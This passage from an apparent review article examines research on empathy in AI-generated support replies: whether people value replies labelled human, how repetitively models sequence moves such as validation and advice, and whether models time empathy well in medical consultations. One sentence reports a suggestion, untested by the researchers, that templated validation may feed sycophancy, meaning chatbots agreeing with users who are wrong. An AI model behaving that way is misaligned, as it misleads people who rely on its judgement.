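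*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find a reply more empathic when they think a human wrote it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies, and some were told that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic, but less so if they suspected that the writer had used AI to edit them. Because a model wrote all the replies, differences in wording can't explain the effect.

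Other evidence for the penalty is weaker. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two preregistered experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, on advice for a friend facing a break-up. In the first, readers rated GPT-4's advice higher than human advice for cognitive empathy (d = 0.50) and motivational empathy (d = 0.34), whatever the label. The label had no significant effect on any rating at the team's threshold, which was stricter than the usual 0.05. But the average ratings of GPT-4's advice were all slightly lower under the AI label, and the label's effect on overall quality (p = 0.038) would have been significant at 0.05. The team had also picked the most human-sounding texts, so some readers may have doubted the AI label.

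GPT-4 had no advantage in emotional empathy in that experiment. Emotional empathy was measured by asking readers whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, which is easier to believe of someone who mentions their own divorce.

Across the experiments, a reply's label matters less to readers than its text. The label may matter more to someone who has shared a real problem than to someone reading advice meant for a stranger. One common explanation for the label's effect is that people value empathy partly for what the giver gives up, and a model gives up nothing comparable to the sleep a friend loses by staying up late to listen.

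### Choosing a human and rating the model higher

Outside experiments, people usually decide whom to turn to before they read a reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, tested that decision in four studies. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from the source they chose. The AI replies in the first two studies came from GPT-4o.

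In the fourth study, participants described six of their own experiences and chose a source for the reply to each. They later received up to two replies written for them, one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | People | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead, seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduates | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduates | 57.8% | 0.83 |
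| 3 | 195 | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows the gap in empathy ratings, except in the first study, where it averages six ratings that also cover comfort and connection. In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. They knew who had written each reply, so the AI's replies scored higher despite any tendency to rate replies lower when they are labeled as AI.

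The preference for humans was modest, amounting in the first study to between 11 and 12 human choices out of 20. A quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time. Curiosity may have pulled the figures towards 50%, since participants had 20 turns and little to lose by trying both decks. The AI's lead was much smaller against carefully selected human replies than against those of ordinary undergraduates, which supports the idea that the quality of the human comparison group accounts for much of the gap in other studies.

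Because participants rated only replies they had asked for, the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Someone might choose the AI for a problem at work and a human for a bereavement, which could be harder to answer well. The researchers compared each person's ratings of the two sources, which controls for differences between people but not between situations.

The link between effort and participants' choices isn't simple. Participants thought the AI put more effort into its replies than the humans did, perhaps because they judged the text as if a person had written it. Replies that seemed effortful also seemed more empathic. In the second and third studies this link was significantly stronger for human writers, so a person who visibly tries hard can close much of the gap.

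In all four studies, participants chose between an AI and a stranger, never their own doctor. The studies therefore can't show whether a patient would prefer a short, hurried reply from that doctor or a long, warm one from a model. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people may accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well, and Wenger adds that AI may be most valuable when nobody else is available.

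## Do models vary the moves they use?

Readers may like each of a model's replies without noticing that it writes much the same reply to everyone. Researchers check for this by comparing large numbers of replies. A model can vary its wording, its choice of moves, or their order, and variety in one of these doesn't guarantee variety in the others.

### Varied words, moves and order

The usual measure of wording is DIST-n, introduced by Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Chatbots at the time tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know", and the team wanted them to produce more varied replies. DIST-n counts the distinct sequences of n words in a model's output and divides by the total number of words:

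DIST-n = number of distinct n-word sequences / total number of words

Suppose a model sends two replies, "I'm sorry you feel sad" and "I'm sorry you feel tired". Six of their ten words are distinct, so DIST-1 is 0.6. They have five distinct word pairs, which DIST-2 divides by the same ten words to give 0.5. The 0.06 that Yao and colleagues reported for CPT is a score of this kind. Longer texts get lower scores because common words such as "you" repeat, so DIST-n scores can be compared fairly only between similar amounts of text.

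DIST-n also doesn't measure meaning. "That makes sense", "Anyone would struggle" and "No wonder" share no words, so their DIST-1 is 1, the maximum, but all three are validation. Li and colleagues added another technique for making outputs differ, but it made only the wording more varied, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

To measure variety in moves, researchers have to code the replies and count how often each move appears. They also have to record where each move starts and ends if they want to measure order. Advice followed by validation may come across quite differently from validation followed by advice.

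### Six models and two groups of people

Gueorguieva and colleagues measured both in two studies, with 3,265 replies by models and 1,290 by people. The first study used the 593 replies to 101 Reddit posts that readers also rated for empathy. These replies came from 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field and from three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Three human coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on 100 of the replies, and one of them coded the rest.

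The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts. The human reply to each was the highest-voted comment of at least 100 words. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies rather than 3,000 because a content filter blocked some posts for GPT-4o. A Claude model did the coding.

The table shows how many of each model's replies contained a move at least once.

| Move | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
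|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 95.2% |
| Validation | 90.1% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 96.0% | 89.1% | 94.6% |
| Advice | 96.0% | 89.1% | 99.0% | 55.2% | 54.6% | 81.0% |

The psychology graduates also relied heavily on paraphrasing (91.0%) and advice (88.6%). They differed more from the models in the less common moves. They disclosed a personal experience in 17.2% of replies, while GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 never did. The graduates also asked questions more often than those three models, which asked one in 5.9% (GPT-4 Turbo), 10.9% (Llama 3.1) and 0.9% (Qwen 2.5) of replies. The Reddit users paraphrased, validated and advised less than the graduates, but 68.2% of them disclosed something about themselves.

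A single reply by a model looks as varied as a human one, and the models' sameness only appears when someone compares many replies. The graduates averaged 5.5 different moves per reply, and the models in the same study averaged 5.1 to 5.5. Reddit users averaged 4.3, fewer than any of the newer models.

Advice was less common in the newer models' responses. The posts and the coder also changed between the studies, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to the models.

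### Matching a reply to the template

To describe the order of moves, Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each move a letter and turned every reply into a string. They then wrote a regular expression, a compact notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. The short version of their template is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

X stands for emotional expression, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, E for empowerment, A for advice and I for information. The symbol `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these", a question mark means "once or not at all", and a plus sign means "one or more times".

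The reply to the sleepless patient becomes VPEAX under the team's codebook. The program works through it from the left.

| Part of the template | Letters matched | Phrase in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| `^X?` | None, since X is optional | |
| `[PV]+` | V, then P | "It makes sense that", "you feel worn out" |
| `[XE]?` | E | "You have kept going, and that counts." |
| `[AIP]+` | A | "You could see a doctor this week." |
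| Left over | X | "I hope you feel better soon." |

The reply fits the short template, which covers four of its five letters, or 80%. The full template continues with `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, where R is reappraisal. A reply that ends partway through the full template still counts if all its letters match. The closing hope matches `[VXER]+`, so the full template covers the whole reply.

A reply that began "I went through this last year" would fail at the first letter, because the template has no place for self-disclosure.

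| Writers | Fit the short template | Fit the full template | Average share of a fitting reply covered by the full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 61.0% | 40.3% | 82% |
| Models, first study | 88% to 92% | 83% to 90% | 85% to 92% |
| Reddit users | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90% |
| Models, second study | 62% to 88% | 60% to 83% | 81% to 91% |

### How strict is the template?

The template is looser than these percentages suggest, because a reply can fit it without giving advice or information. Paraphrasing belongs to both `[PV]` and `[AIP]`, so "It makes sense that you feel worn out" fits the short template by itself, as V followed by P. Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of its replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% had either, yet 87.9% fitted the short template. At least 13.7% of its replies must therefore have fitted it with neither.

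After the opening, the full template hardly restricts the order of moves. `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` together contain seven of the ten moves, and a reply can mix those seven in any order. A reply fails to match only if a question, a personal story or an offer of help comes before the template is complete. The template therefore mainly shows that models open in a similar way and leave out the same three moves.

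The pattern is still real, but part of the gap between models and people comes from self-disclosure, which a chatbot can hardly offer honestly. Models shouldn't invent personal experiences to make their replies more diverse. A useful check would be to shuffle the moves within each reply and count how many replies still fit the pattern. Comparing that count with the original would show how much the order of the moves matters.

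The team found the template by searching the first study's replies for patterns that fitted well, which tends to inflate the fit. The second study is a fairer test because the template was already fixed. In that study, fit fell only slightly for Llama, from 85.1% to 82.9%, but dropped from 90.1% to 59.9% for Qwen. Qwen3 was the newest model in the study, so newer models may be following this template less, though one model is weak evidence of a trend.

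The models and the graduates also had different instructions in the first study. The models were told to act as peer supporters and write 100 to 150 words, a limit GPT-4 Turbo far exceeded. The graduates were told to write as a close friend, at any length. A friend might be more likely than a peer supporter to tell a story or offer to come round.

The choice of people mattered even more. The graduates fitted the full template about six times as often as the Reddit users, and the two groups' rates for the ten moves correlated at only 0.37. Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that a few graduates may have used AI, which would make the human replies look more like the models'. Both groups are unusual, and doctors or counsellors might fit the template more often than either.

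The comparison is also uneven because it sets replies from a single model against replies from many people. A thousand comments by different Reddit users will vary more than a thousand replies by any one of them. For a person who always confides in the same friend, the relevant comparison is between a model and that friend, who may also have favourite phrases and a usual order of moves. The graduates wrote about ten replies each, so researchers could use those replies to check how often individuals repeat themselves.

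### Tests on 2026 models

In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) studied much newer models. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 54 messages about everyday emotional difficulties, ranging from raw venting to practical requests. Each model then answered every message with no earlier conversation or special instructions, producing 162 replies. Two clinically trained coders, who didn't know which model wrote which reply, built the categories from the text.

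| Category | Replies containing it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging and validating | 89.5% |
| Suggestions for handling the emotion | 84.6% |
| Interpreting the emotion | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions | 49.4% |
| Exploration and questions | 35.2% |
| Other, mostly human-sounding remarks about itself and simple encouragement | 33.3% |
| Naming an emotion the user hadn't named | 32.1% |
| Safety, such as crisis resources | 3.1% |

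The low figure for safety is unsurprising, because the team excluded messages about suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania.

Validation and suggestions were about as common as in the older models, but the models differed in how often they asked questions. Claude invited the user to explore their experience in about two-thirds of its replies, and Gemini did so in fewer than a tenth. Gemini often told users what they were feeling. GPT-5.5 and Claude each did so in about 20% of replies, which implies that Gemini did in more than half. Notsu and colleagues describe the models as largely convergent, which is fair for the most common moves, but someone who wants to be asked about their problem would have a quite different experience with Claude than with Gemini.

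This study can't confirm or refute the template, because the team reported which categories appeared but not their order. It also had no human replies for comparison, and the models wrote the messages they answered. Real messages may be messier and draw more varied replies.

Kumar and colleagues directly compared some recent models with people, using the setting of their coaching experiment. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each played the supporter in 100 conversations, 20 for each of five troubles. The researchers defined a message's novelty as 1 minus its similarity to the most similar message from another conversation about the same trouble. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of meaning, so a paraphrase still counts as similar.

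The models' average novelty was between 0.178 and 0.203, compared with about 0.44 for a random sample of human conversations. The measure covers content rather than order, but it shows that the sameness isn't confined to models from 2024. The comparison is again between one model and many people. The human conversations with the highest empathy scores were also less novel than the random sample, averaging 0.35 to 0.38, so some of the models' sameness may come from doing what the scoring rewards.

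### Approval and caring in answers to patients

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, looked for uniformity in the emotional tone of answers to two sets of medical questions. They used a classifier to identify the dominant emotion in each answer from a list of 28. The models included the medical model Med-PaLM 2 and general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Approval and caring dominated the models' answers, but the comparison with physicians differed between the two sets of questions.

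The first set came from American government health websites. Approval was the dominant emotion in 78.4% of the experts' own answers, compared with 92.2% of GPT-5's and 86.3% of Claude's. Expert answers of this kind were already nearly uniform, so the models added little uniformity. When the team had Med-PaLM 2 or the general model Mixtral rewrite the experts' answers more warmly, caring became dominant in 76.5%, up from 7.8% in the originals, so one nearly uniform tone replaced another.

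The second set came from an online consultation service where patients describe their own problems. Caring was dominant in 33.3% of the physicians' answers, 92.0% of GPT-5's and 82.0% of Claude's, although nobody had asked these models to be empathic. This is better evidence of convergence, because the physicians' answers varied much more than the models'.

The team tested only 50 questions from each set, and the classifier is imprecise. A companion classifier for positive and negative sentiment rated 82% of Claude's answers to the website questions as "very negative", apparently because it scored cautious wording as negative. A caring tone is also different from a move. "Please see a doctor soon" and "I'm sorry you're in pain" might both count as caring, although the first gives advice and the second expresses the writer's feelings.

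Replika, a companion app, shows a similar concentration. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested it with simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns per scenario. Curiosity was the primary emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%, while the simulated users' two most common emotions made up only 36.5% of their messages. Some of this narrowness is appropriate, since a supporter has good reason to be less emotional than the person in distress.

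### Repetition from one turn to the next

A model that uses the same moves in reply to different people may still vary them within a conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested this in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* by measuring "stickiness", the probability that a move in one turn reappears in the supporter's next turn. They coded 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and 50 Lend an Ear conversations with human supporters. Stickiness was 0.50 to 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for the human supporters.

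Length may explain much of this gap, because a turn with more moves is more likely to repeat one by chance. In the same paper, human turns averaged 21 words and 1.97 different moves, while an untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 75 words and 4.65 moves. If both picked from the ten moves at random, a move would recur about 20% of the time for humans and 47% for Qwen3. The actual figures were 27% and 57%. By this rough calculation, most of the difference comes from Qwen3 using more moves per turn.

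Zhan and colleagues have evidence that chance doesn't fully explain the older models' repetition. These models were much more likely to use a move if their previous turn contained it, while for people the previous turn made little difference. But the models and people were in different conversations. Some users may have asked for advice throughout and others never, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no tendency to repeat its moves.

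The team's claim that standard similarity measures miss the repetition holds for BERTScore, which was about 0.86 for both models and people. But a simple count of repeated wording would have caught part of it, because consecutive turns by models shared word pairs four to five times as often as consecutive turns by people.

### Training a model to change its moves

Zhan and colleagues then tried to reduce the repetition by training small Qwen3 models with rewards. One reward came from a model that scores the quality of counselling replies. Another compared the mix of moves in the current reply, Q, with the mix in the previous one, P:

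D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(k) × log(Q(k) / P(k))

The sum runs over the ten moves, and Q(k) and P(k) are the shares of move k. D is zero if the mix hasn't changed, and it grows when the new reply relies on moves that the previous one hardly used. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. A model judge gave the empathy scores, which combine the six Lend an Ear behaviours on a five-point scale.

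| Version of the model | Different moves per reply | Stickiness | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be empathic | 4.65 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Also told which moves it had already used | 4.54 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Trained for quality | 6.58 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Trained for quality and for changing moves between turns | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Trained for quality and for many moves in one reply | 8.83 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

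Training for quality alone made the model more repetitive, which suggests one way chatbots could acquire the habit. Rewarding many moves within a reply made the repetition much worse, because a model that uses nearly every move in each reply has few new ones left for the next.

Rewarding change between turns reduced repetition without lowering the empathy score. But most of the improvement in empathy came from the quality reward, and simply telling the model which moves it had used reduced repetition just as much. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, repeated its moves as much after the combined training as before (0.51 both times). All versions answered prewritten conversations, so nobody knows whether the trained model would keep varying its moves with a live user.

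### Who notices the sameness?

Ratings of single replies can't show whether people mind the sameness. In the first template study, each reader rated only four to eight replies, written by a mix of people and models, and the replies all addressed different posts or came from different writers. But if a model's replies fit the template 85% of the time, a regular user who asks it for support ten times should see the pattern eight or nine times.

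Some evidence suggests that regular users mind repetition. Zhan and colleagues had satisfaction ratings for 69 of their conversations, and users who encountered more stickiness were less willing to use the system again (rank correlation −0.287, p = 0.017). But this was the only significant result among eight correlations, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Stickiness had no clear relationship with whether users felt engaged or had a positive interaction.

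Reports from longer use are consistent with models repeating their moves. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites an earlier system, Socrates 2.0, whose questions came to seem repetitive with continued use. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) studied a chatbot that coached people to be more active, and users said some later sessions could feel repetitive and too short. They also wanted more advice on increasing their step count, so the problem may have been thin content rather than a repeated order of moves. Many didn't notice when the researchers switched between more and less empathic versions.

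A familiar order can also be useful. In their framework for judging supportive replies, Kumar and colleagues recommend acknowledging a feeling before offering solutions, which is roughly how the template begins. That may be why the psychology graduates followed the template so much more often than the Reddit users. A patient who hears the same sensible opening from every nurse isn't necessarily getting worse care. The order becomes a problem when it doesn't suit the situation, for example when a model validates a belief it should question. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that this habit could contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong, but they didn't test the link.

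They also worry that people will start to imitate the template or expect it from their friends. The coaching experiment is mildly reassuring. Kumar and colleagues looked for such templates in the participants' messages and found the most common one in 12.5% of conversations. Among people who had only the model coach, it appeared in 13.0% of first conversations and 12.6% of third ones. But these people had a single session with a coach that taught general principles, so the experiment can't show how years of reading chatbot replies might affect people.

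### Can a templated reply be sensitive?

A template fixes the order of moves but not their content. "It makes sense that you feel worn out" and "It makes sense that you're furious with your brother" have the same code, VP, but neither would help the other person. Gueorguieva and colleagues similarly note that the models referred back to what each person had written, so their replies weren't generic. To write a good paraphrase, a model has to identify what the person feels, and researchers can look for signs of this inside the model.

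Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify emotions from the internal activity of Llama 3.2, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. They recorded this activity as the model processed short descriptions of situations from Empathetic Dialogues, each labelled with one of ten emotions. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the description. The internal activity therefore carried information about the emotion, but using it improved accuracy by only about nine percentage points over using the words alone.

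The team also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. Words related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the user's other words. But the instructions also asked the model to rate how emotional the situation was, which may have directed its attention to those words. A high attention weight also doesn't prove that a word influenced the reply.

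Finally, Bollepally and colleagues compared the internal representation of each message with that of the model's reply. On average, similarity to the pattern for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the message to 0.125 in the reply. It fell most for furious and angry users and rose slightly for grateful ones. This could mean that the model stopped tracking the user's anger and produced pleasant, neutral language, or equally that it answered anger calmly, as a good listener often would. The team had no human ratings to distinguish between these explanations.

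The study covers one small model and didn't code the moves in its replies, so it doesn't test the template directly. It does show that a model can distinguish emotions internally, so a repeated order of moves doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the user's emotion. But a model could detect grief and still give the same reply it gives everyone. Researchers could test this by changing only the emotion in a message, for instance from grief to anger, and checking whether the reply differs in its moves, its content or only the name of the feeling.

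## Do models make the right move at the right time in sensitive consultations?

An empathic move is appropriate if it fits the person, the moment and the facts, so detecting that someone is grieving isn't enough to decide what to write to them. One patient may want only sympathy, while another may find a paragraph of it tiresome. Comfort that helps at the start of a consultation can interrupt a patient who has moved on to practical questions. When someone mentions suicidal thoughts, a referral fits the moment even if they didn't ask for one. Reassurance that is kind and well timed can still be inappropriate because it is factually wrong.

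How much empathy a reply shows is a separate question from whether that empathy is appropriate, though raters may not separate the two. In *Assessing retina-specific ophthalmic counseling generated by an early public large language model*, Choo, Durham and Patel (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 advise six fictional patients with eye disease. Eighteen ophthalmologists, who didn't know that a model had written the advice, rated both the amount of empathy and its appropriateness from 1 to 5. The two median ratings were identical for five of the six replies. The other reply, to a patient with less urgent diabetic eye disease, scored 3 for amount and 4 for appropriateness. Either the ophthalmologists found the two questions hard to separate, or they thought most of the replies would have been more appropriate with more empathy. The replies date from February 2024, so they are weak evidence about current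 models.

### Fourteen volunteers and four chatbot psychiatrists

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues tested how instructions to show more empathy affect chatbots that play psychiatrists. Fourteen volunteers aged 18 to 31, ranging from healthy to severely depressed, each talked to four chatbots and rated each one on a scale of 1 to 4. Three were versions of ChatGPT. The first was told to be kind, use varied empathic strategies, work through a checklist of symptoms and ask follow-up questions. The second lacked the empathy instructions, and the third lacked the checklist. The fourth chatbot was CPT, a much smaller model trained on the D4 dialogues.

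| Chatbot | Empathy | Engagement | Expertise | Symptom areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, full instructions | 3.36 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, no empathy instructions | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.00 | 66% |
| ChatGPT, no checklist | 3.43 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 38% |
| CPT, trained on D4 | 2.71 | 2.64 | 3.29 | 62% |

The empathy instructions raised the empathy scores, but the version without them was the most engaging, and volunteers wrote their longest messages to it. Chen and colleagues had expected the full instructions to work best, so they read the conversations to find out why they hadn't. The chatbot had repeated phrases such as "I understand your feelings" several times in one conversation. They concluded that this repetition made it seem to rely on pre-written templates instead of understanding the patient.

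That explanation is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not something the volunteers said. The version without a checklist had the same empathy instructions and was more engaging than the full version, so the long list of demands may have been part of the problem. With only 14 people and no significance tests, a few strong opinions could also have produced the gap.

The version without a checklist scored highest for both empathy and expertise. Its questions followed from what the patient had just written, which probably made patients feel better understood. But it covered only 38% of the areas that a depression diagnosis requires.

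Human psychiatrists, who talked to simulated patients in another part of the study, used every empathic strategy, but less often than the two chatbots with empathy instructions. They said real appointments leave little time for these strategies and that talking to a chatbot had affected their behavior.

### Does the message call for empathy?

Most scoring methods start from the reply, but a coder can also start from the patient's message. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Empathy Applicability Framework for coding messages this way. The framework borrows two of the three mechanisms in EPITOME, which scores replies on support forums, and leaves out the third, exploration, because it deals with single messages. For each mechanism, a coder looks for cues that the message does or doesn't call for it.

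| Mechanism | Cues that it applies | Cues that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction (warmth or concern) | Severe negative emotion; implied distress; serious symptoms; concern for relatives | Routine health management; purely factual questions; neutral descriptions of symptoms; hypothetical questions |
| Interpretation (showing understanding) | A stated feeling; circumstances that affect the person's emotions; symptoms with an emotional impact; distressing uncertainty about health | The same cues, provided the message has no distressing context |

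A reply to the sleepless patient needs both, because she writes that she keeps thinking she is letting everyone down. Neither is needed in reply to a question about the usual dose of vitamin D, where sympathy would only delay the answer.

Two trained annotators in Pakistan, neither of them a clinician, applied the framework to 1,296 real questions from online medical services. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.52 for emotional reactions and 0.40 for interpretations. The team compared GPT-4o's labels with theirs only on the 820 questions where the annotators had agreed, which removed the hardest third. GPT-4o's higher kappas of 0.61 and 0.66 therefore don't show that it is a better judge.

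About half of the questions the team used to test its classifiers called for an emotional reaction, and about half called for an interpretation. A model that follows the usual template of opening every reply by acknowledging feelings would therefore often do so unnecessarily, at least by these annotators' standards. A small classifier trained on their labels reached an F1 of 0.92 for emotional reactions and 0.87 for interpretations, averaged over the two labels "applicable" and "not applicable". OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model given only the definitions, scored 0.40 and 0.53. General skill with language was apparently not enough to match these annotators' judgements.

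Patients' unstated distress causes much of the disagreement. The paper's first author reviewed 50 disputed questions and concluded that more than half could be read as either worry or a request for facts. When someone asked about pain and the menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty and the male annotator saw a diagnostic question.

GPT-4o also labelled symptoms as serious more readily than the annotators did. For this reason, it marked 100 questions as calling for an emotional reaction that neither annotator had marked. In a sample of 25, the reviewer agreed with the model 40% of the time, for instance about complications after a liver transplant. The reviewer thought it had overstated the seriousness 44% of the time, as with a numb lip after dental problems. The model also often treated physical discomfort as emotional distress. Randhawa and colleagues suspect a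 Western bias in its training, but no Western annotators labelled the same questions, so the disagreement could equally reflect a difference between models and people.

The framework gives only a yes-or-no label for whether empathy applies, so it doesn't indicate how much empathy to show or when to stop. The team also didn't test whether replies written with the framework's help suited patients better.

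### Comfort in place of help, and help in place of comfort

Even when a message clearly expresses distress, a model has to choose between comfort, practical help and a mixture of the two. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested this choice with 18 models and 230 invented requests for advice. In one of their examples, someone who has just lost their job is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that recommends taking time to process the loss and leaning on friends, but doesn't mention applying for unemployment benefits, replaces the help the person asked for with comfort, which Ariel and Laban call goal displacement. In 35 other scenarios, the person is distressed and wants only support, so the opposite failure is possible, unsolicited problem-solving.

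Raters score replies with a deletion test, mentally removing every purely supportive sentence and judging what remains. If the rest is a complete answer, the comfort hasn't displaced anything, however much of it there was. In the reply to the sleepless patient, only "You could see a doctor this week" remains, which would be a thin answer if she had asked how to sleep better.

| Situation | Failure | Range across models |
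|---|---|---|
| A practical obstacle, with or without distress (130 scenarios) | Comfort or encouragement replaces needed help | 0.0% to 37.7% |
| Distress and a wish for support (35 scenarios) | Problem-solving replaces wanted support | Up to 41.9% |

Some models that almost never made the first mistake often made the second. They had apparently learned to provide substance but not to judge when someone wants it. Models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, tended to make the first mistake less often (rank correlation −0.706 across 15 models).

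Training can change these habits. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training. After training on example replies, the model offered comfort instead of help in 52.3% of the scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle. After further training on pairs of replies in which one was marked as better, the rate fell to 13.8%.

People can apply the deletion test fairly reliably. Two outside raters scored 191 replies, and the weighted kappa between their displacement scores and Ariel and Laban's was 0.82. It was only 0.49 between the outside raters and two model judges, so automating the test would lose much of that reliability.

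The failure rates don't estimate how often models make these mistakes in everyday use, because Ariel and Laban wrote every scenario and checked that each one would draw at least one leading model into the error. They also decided what each person wanted, whereas real users may not make that clear or may not know.

### Choosing a stage of support before replying

One way to improve timing is to have a system decide what the conversation needs before it replies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach for an Emotional Support Dialogue*, built such a system from anonymised Chinese counselling sessions. It uses the same three stages of support as ESConv (exploration, comfort and action), which need not come in that order.

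For each new message, one model predicts the stage and a broad technique (clarification, support or challenge), and another predicts the person's emotions. The system then looks up similar moments in real sessions and adds the counsellors' labelled responses to the prompt. A language model writes the reply using the predictions and these responses.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time.

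| Version of the system | Human-rated empathy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.89 |
| Without emotion labels | 0.86 |
| Without stage and technique labels | 0.80 |
| With fixed examples instead of similar moments | 0.73 |

Without the stage and technique labels, replies used general phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", so the labels seem to help, although relevant examples helped more. But the team removed both kinds of label together, so the effect of the stage label alone is unknown. The raters also judged empathy, not timing, and a more specific reply is not necessarily better timed.

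Wang and colleagues report no score for the timing of whole replies that is comparable to the D4 team's F1 of 0.24. In their closest test, eight clinical professionals rated whether the support strategy suited the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 2. One model averaged 1.07 before training on the counselling data and 1.39 afterwards, while the real counsellors' responses averaged 1.31. That test measured the effect of the training without the extra step of predicting a stage before each reply. The scores may also underrate the counsellors, since most of their responses were transcribed speech, without the tone of voice.

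The team's error analysis includes some timing failures, in which the system skipped comfort and went straight to action. Better labels may be hard to obtain, because even trained annotators agreed only moderately on the stage (kappa 0.59) and less on the technique (0.42).

### Two fears about the same aneurysm

Researchers can test fit more precisely by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only what the patient feels. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues did this in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026), using 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may bleed. Treatment is risky too, so the choice between treatment and observation is often close. A hospital's specialist team had recommended observation in 49 cases and treatment in 18.

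The researchers gave each case to Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in four versions. One was a clinician's summary, one was a neutral account by the patient, and two added a sentence expressing fear, one of treatment and the other of leaving the aneurysm untreated. Each model answered each version five times. A program then searched the replies to the two fearful versions for empathic phrases, both in the first 200 characters and anywhere in the text.

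| Model | Empathic opening, fears treatment | Empathic opening, fears no treatment | Empathy anywhere, fears treatment | Empathy anywhere, fears no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 85% | 43% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 28% | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The same sentence expressing fear could therefore get a sympathetic opening from one model but not from another. The share of Claude's replies that opened with sympathy fell from 48% to 28%, but the share with empathy anywhere in the reply hardly changed, so the phrases mostly moved later. GPT-5.4 wrote about 98 words per reply and seldom mentioned the fear. When patients were afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated, only 5% of its replies contained any word for anxiety.

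Gemini's pattern may be more appropriate than it looks. It recommended against treatment in about three-fifths of cases, whichever fear the patient expressed. That advice is welcome to someone who dreads surgery but bad news for someone who dreads waiting, so there is a good argument for acknowledging the second patient's fear before giving it. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and nobody rated whether the openings suited the patients. A list of phrases would also miss sympathy expressed in words that aren't on it. Because the team didn't search the replies to the neutral accounts, we can't tell from the figures whether stating a fear made the models more empathic.

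Adding a fear to the neutral account also changed some of the advice, though the medical facts were the same. The recommendation moved to the specialists' choice in 10 cases and to some other option in 18. The researchers conclude that anxiety moved the models' advice away from expert opinion. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each shift were equally likely to go either way. The count also treats a move from one wrong option to another as a move away from the specialists.

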